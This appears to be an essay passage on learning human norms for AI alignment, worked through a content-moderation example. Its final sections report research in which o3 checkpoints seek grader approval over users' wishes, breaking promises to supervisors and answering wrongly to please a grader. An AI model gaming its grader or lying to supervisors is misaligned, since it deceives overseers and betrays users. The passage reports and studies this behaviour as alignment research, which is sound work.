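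*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* sets out what such a system would need. No feedback can count as certain, so a moderator should be able to answer "remove, but I'm only 70% sure". The system should also be able to reinterpret old feedback. If it learns that moderators overlook sarcasm, it should start to treat their past "keep" votes on sarcastic posts as weaker evidence. (Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that it could not learn this from the votes alone.)

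People should also be able to criticise how the system reached an answer, which Demski calls process-level feedback. A moderator might agree that a post should come down but object that the model removed it because of the author's dialect. Ordinary training on the label "remove" would reinforce that reasoning.

Demski wants process-level feedback to reach the whole process. If a separate component learned from such criticism and corrected the rest of the system, nobody could correct that component, which might be just as mistaken. Lessons learned at one level should also carry over to others, because people can comment on only a limited number of levels.

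Demski sketched one possible design, based on quantilizers. A quantilizer takes a distribution of options that are probably safe and picks at random from the top-scoring fraction p. It doesn't just pick the highest-scoring option, because a slightly faulty scoring function may be badly wrong about extreme options. Suppose one in 100,000 options in that distribution is disastrous and p is 1%. Even if every disastrous option got a top score, the chance of picking one would be at most 1 in 1,000.

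Someone still has to supply the scoring function, the safe distribution and p. In Demski's design, quantilizers choose these too. The system has a pool of candidates, each containing an answer and its own version of all three. It draws three candidates, takes the scoring function from one, the safe distribution from another and p from the last, and uses them to pick a new candidate. If Q stands for this step, the aim is a pool X that the step leaves unchanged:

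$$x_1, x_2, x_3 \sim X \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; Q(x_1, x_2, x_3) \sim X$$

Like HCH, this equation can have many solutions. A pool could be stable if its candidates all tolerated sarcasm and scored others highly for tolerating it, but a pool whose candidates all condemned sarcasm could be stable too. The starting pool determines the result. Demski warns that harmful candidates in the starting pool could select innocent-looking successors with subtle faults and then disappear, leaving nothing for later feedback to remove. The design also fails one of Demski's own requirements, because it translates feedback into changes by a fixed rule and so cannot fully reinterpret that feedback.

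Rohin Shah, who also works on alignment, doubts that people could give good feedback at such high levels of abstraction. When people think about how a system should learn to learn, they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. Shah also suggests that a method for interpreting feedback may only need to be good enough to lead to good outcomes, and that treating feedback as uncertain often helps. I find this persuasive for ordinary moderation, because a platform can check a roughly right method against posts its moderators understand. Demski's requirements matter more for a system that will keep learning where nobody can check its conclusions.

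### Keeping the objective uncertain

People may also hold principles that no single ranking can satisfy. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* takes examples from population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people. If everyone in a small, very happy population becomes slightly happier and many people whose lives are barely worth living are added, the outcome seems no worse. If the added group is large enough, equalising everyone's happiness just above that group's level also seems no worse. Making everyone very slightly happier is then an improvement. Yet many people think the original population is at least as good as the resulting huge one, whose lives are barely worth living. The first three judgements together imply that the huge population is better, so no consistent ranking can satisfy all four.

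Eckersley argues that learning the objective from human feedback does not solve this. If the learned function ranks every outcome, it must violate at least one of the principles. He proposes an objective that leaves some comparisons uncertain.

One version lets the system treat two outcomes as incomparable. It must do so for at least two comparisons in the circle, because if it left only one open, the others would together imply its answer.

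The other version gives each comparison a probability. Eckersley proves that, for a circle of k comparisons, at least one principle must be violated with probability 1/k or more. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the k principles, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1 and cannot all be below 1/k. In the population example, at least one principle therefore has at least a 25% chance of being violated.

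A system with an uncertain objective could act when one option is clearly best and ask a person when none is. Eckersley also conjectures, but does not prove, that powerful systems with uncertain objectives would be less inclined to take power away from others.

The main difficulty is deciding what to do when the objective gives no clear answer. Eckersley lists possibilities such as doing nothing, choosing at random and asking for supervision, and concedes that none is ideal. For the platform, doing nothing leaves the post up, and asking for supervision returns the question to moderators who are already divided. Another option is to give up one of the conflicting principles, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a system while people disagree about which to give up. However, choosing at random also violates some principle whenever it picks the wrong option.

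### Conventions and changing selves

In *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2020), Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms consider how people can reach a decision when there is no fact about whose interests weigh more. Utilitarians want to maximise total satisfaction, but this requires a common unit for different people's satisfaction, and nobody can observe one.

Suppose Ann wrote "Whatever you say, boss" and wants it to stay up, while Ben, the person addressed, wants it removed. Ann compares how much each of them has at stake, using her own scale u:

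$$a = \frac{u(\text{Ann's best outcome}) - u(\text{Ann's worst outcome})}{u(\text{Ben's best outcome}) - u(\text{Ben's worst outcome})}$$

Ben estimates the same ratio on his own scale and calls it b. At first Ann thinks she has three times as much at stake as Ben, so a = 3, while Ben thinks she has half as much, so b = 0.5. They take turns conceding until the two ratios match. If they meet at 1.2, they agree that Ann has more at stake, and the post stays. If Ann concedes more and they meet at 0.8, the post comes down. Neither result is the true ratio. Narens and Skyrms regard the outcome as a convention, an arrangement people settle on but that could have been different.

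This helps explain how people settle disputes without a common unit, and a model could try to predict where they would settle. However, the procedure favours whoever starts with an extreme estimate or refuses to concede. A convention can also satisfy the people who agreed to it but be bad for people who had no part in it, as when two people agree to rob a bank.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew deals with a similar conflict within one person. Pettigrew proposes that someone whose values will change should decide by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves believe and value. Under this proposal, a moderator who used to be lenient and expects to become strict would average the beliefs and values of those two selves with their present ones.

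| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Equal weights | Half the weight on the future self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of removing the post | 2 | 5 | 9 | 5.33 | **6.25** |
| Value of keeping the post | 8 | 6 | 3 | **5.67** | 5.00 |

The post stays up if the selves get equal weight, and comes down if the future self gets half the weight. Pettigrew gives considerations for setting the weights, but no formula. A past self deserves more weight if it made sacrifices for its goals, and a future self deserves more if it will share more of the person's present beliefs, hopes and fears.

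In the kidney experiments, researchers could not tell whether people were wiser or just more tired when they gave their later answers. Pettigrew's method would let a developer use both the early and the late answers, but the developer would still have to decide how much to trust each. The method also gives weight to a future self whose values the present self finds appalling. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) add in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that averaging over selves overlooks the practical unity that makes someone one person rather than a series of moments.

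### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target. People construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence of those things. A system should instead follow standards that suit its role, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. An AI assistant should do what a good assistant does, such as admitting when it doesn't know what someone values, leaving hard choices to the person who has to live with them, and refusing to help harm others.

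On this view, developers already train chatbots on norms without calling it that. Raters who compare two replies usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, not which they would personally enjoy. This distinction affects how a developer should combine their answers. Counting everyone equally may be reasonable when the question is what most users would like, and standard reward-model training does roughly that through the Borda count. But if the question is whether a comment demeans a minority, most raters may not notice the problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight in such cases to the people the harm affects most, partly because they tend to know more about it.

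The best argument for negotiated norms is that they require less agreement than a ranking of all outcomes. People with very different values can accept the same speed limit. Different systems can also follow different norms, so a political forum and a children's site can have different limits on insults.

Negotiations can fail, in which case Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system could follow norms people would hypothetically agree to. They add that when a system has little effect on outsiders, each group can run its own system. Disagreement is more dangerous when one group's system harms others, but then everyone has a reason to negotiate some minimum standards.

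Asking what people would hypothetically agree to works well when they disagree about which norms to adopt, but it helps less when they disagree about how to apply one. The moderators who split over "Whatever you say, boss" had all accepted the rule "remove a post if it is insulting enough". What they would hypothetically agree to about this post is also unknown, so somebody would have to predict it.

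### When judgements become a training signal

Whichever target a developer chooses, nobody can convene a panel or hold a negotiation after every reply a chatbot produces in training, so the chatbot learns from a grader, such as a reward model, that stands in for the target. The grader's mistakes then matter more than you would expect from its accuracy.

Suppose a chatbot could give 1,000 different replies to a request, and raters would approve of 20 of them. A reward model approves all 20, but also wrongly approves 2% of the other 980, which is about 20 more. It classifies about 98% of the replies correctly, but about half of those it approves are bad. Training the chatbot only to get the reward model's approval does not steer it towards the good half, and will favour the bad replies if they are easier to produce or score slightly higher.

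A model that only forecasts moderators' decisions makes mistakes on whatever posts happen to arrive. But training a chatbot against a grader steers it towards replies that the grader rates too highly. More labels on ordinary replies may not help much, because few of those replies contain the same faults. The developer needs people to judge the trained chatbot's replies, and to keep doing so as the chatbot changes.

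A model may also learn to pursue the grader's approval, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because graders usually reward what users and developers want. When they do, a model that aims to help the user behaves identically to one that aims to satisfy the grader, just as the two moderators always agree about posts full of slurs. To tell the two kinds of model apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader.

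They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain coding style, f, while another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then measured how often each copy used f:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{other party wants } f)$$

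A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. The two must conflict, because a model that learned only that the grader liked a style might infer that users liked it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers put these claims in training documents because a model might treat them as false, or identify them as a test, if they appeared in a prompt.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that the average grader gap over 14 coding tests grew from the early versions to the late ones, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of these other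 parties against each other. The increase in the grader gap was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
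|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version usually did what it believed the grader wanted, whether that was lying or being honest, even when the leadership wanted the opposite. Its 9% is therefore poor evidence that it valued honesty. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

The invented documents described situations much like the promise test, which probably made the effect larger. But both versions had the same kind of documents, so the similarity alone does not explain why the gap was 78 percentage points for the late version and 16 for the early one. Neither version had safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that the public used.

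To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. It leaned more towards users than the original model did, which suggests that the method is better at detecting changes than at measuring how reward-seeking a model is overall. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tasks. This model's grader gap for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. For a second model that Redwood had trained to cheat, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

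When a model has learned the wrong goal, developers usually correct it by adding examples where the wrong goal and the right one lead to different behaviour. This may not work for reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's scores will also score well on the new examples. Suppose a platform discovers that its chatbot insults users in slang that the grader does not recognise, and starts to penalise those replies. The chatbot may learn not to insult people, or it may learn only which slang the grader now recognises.
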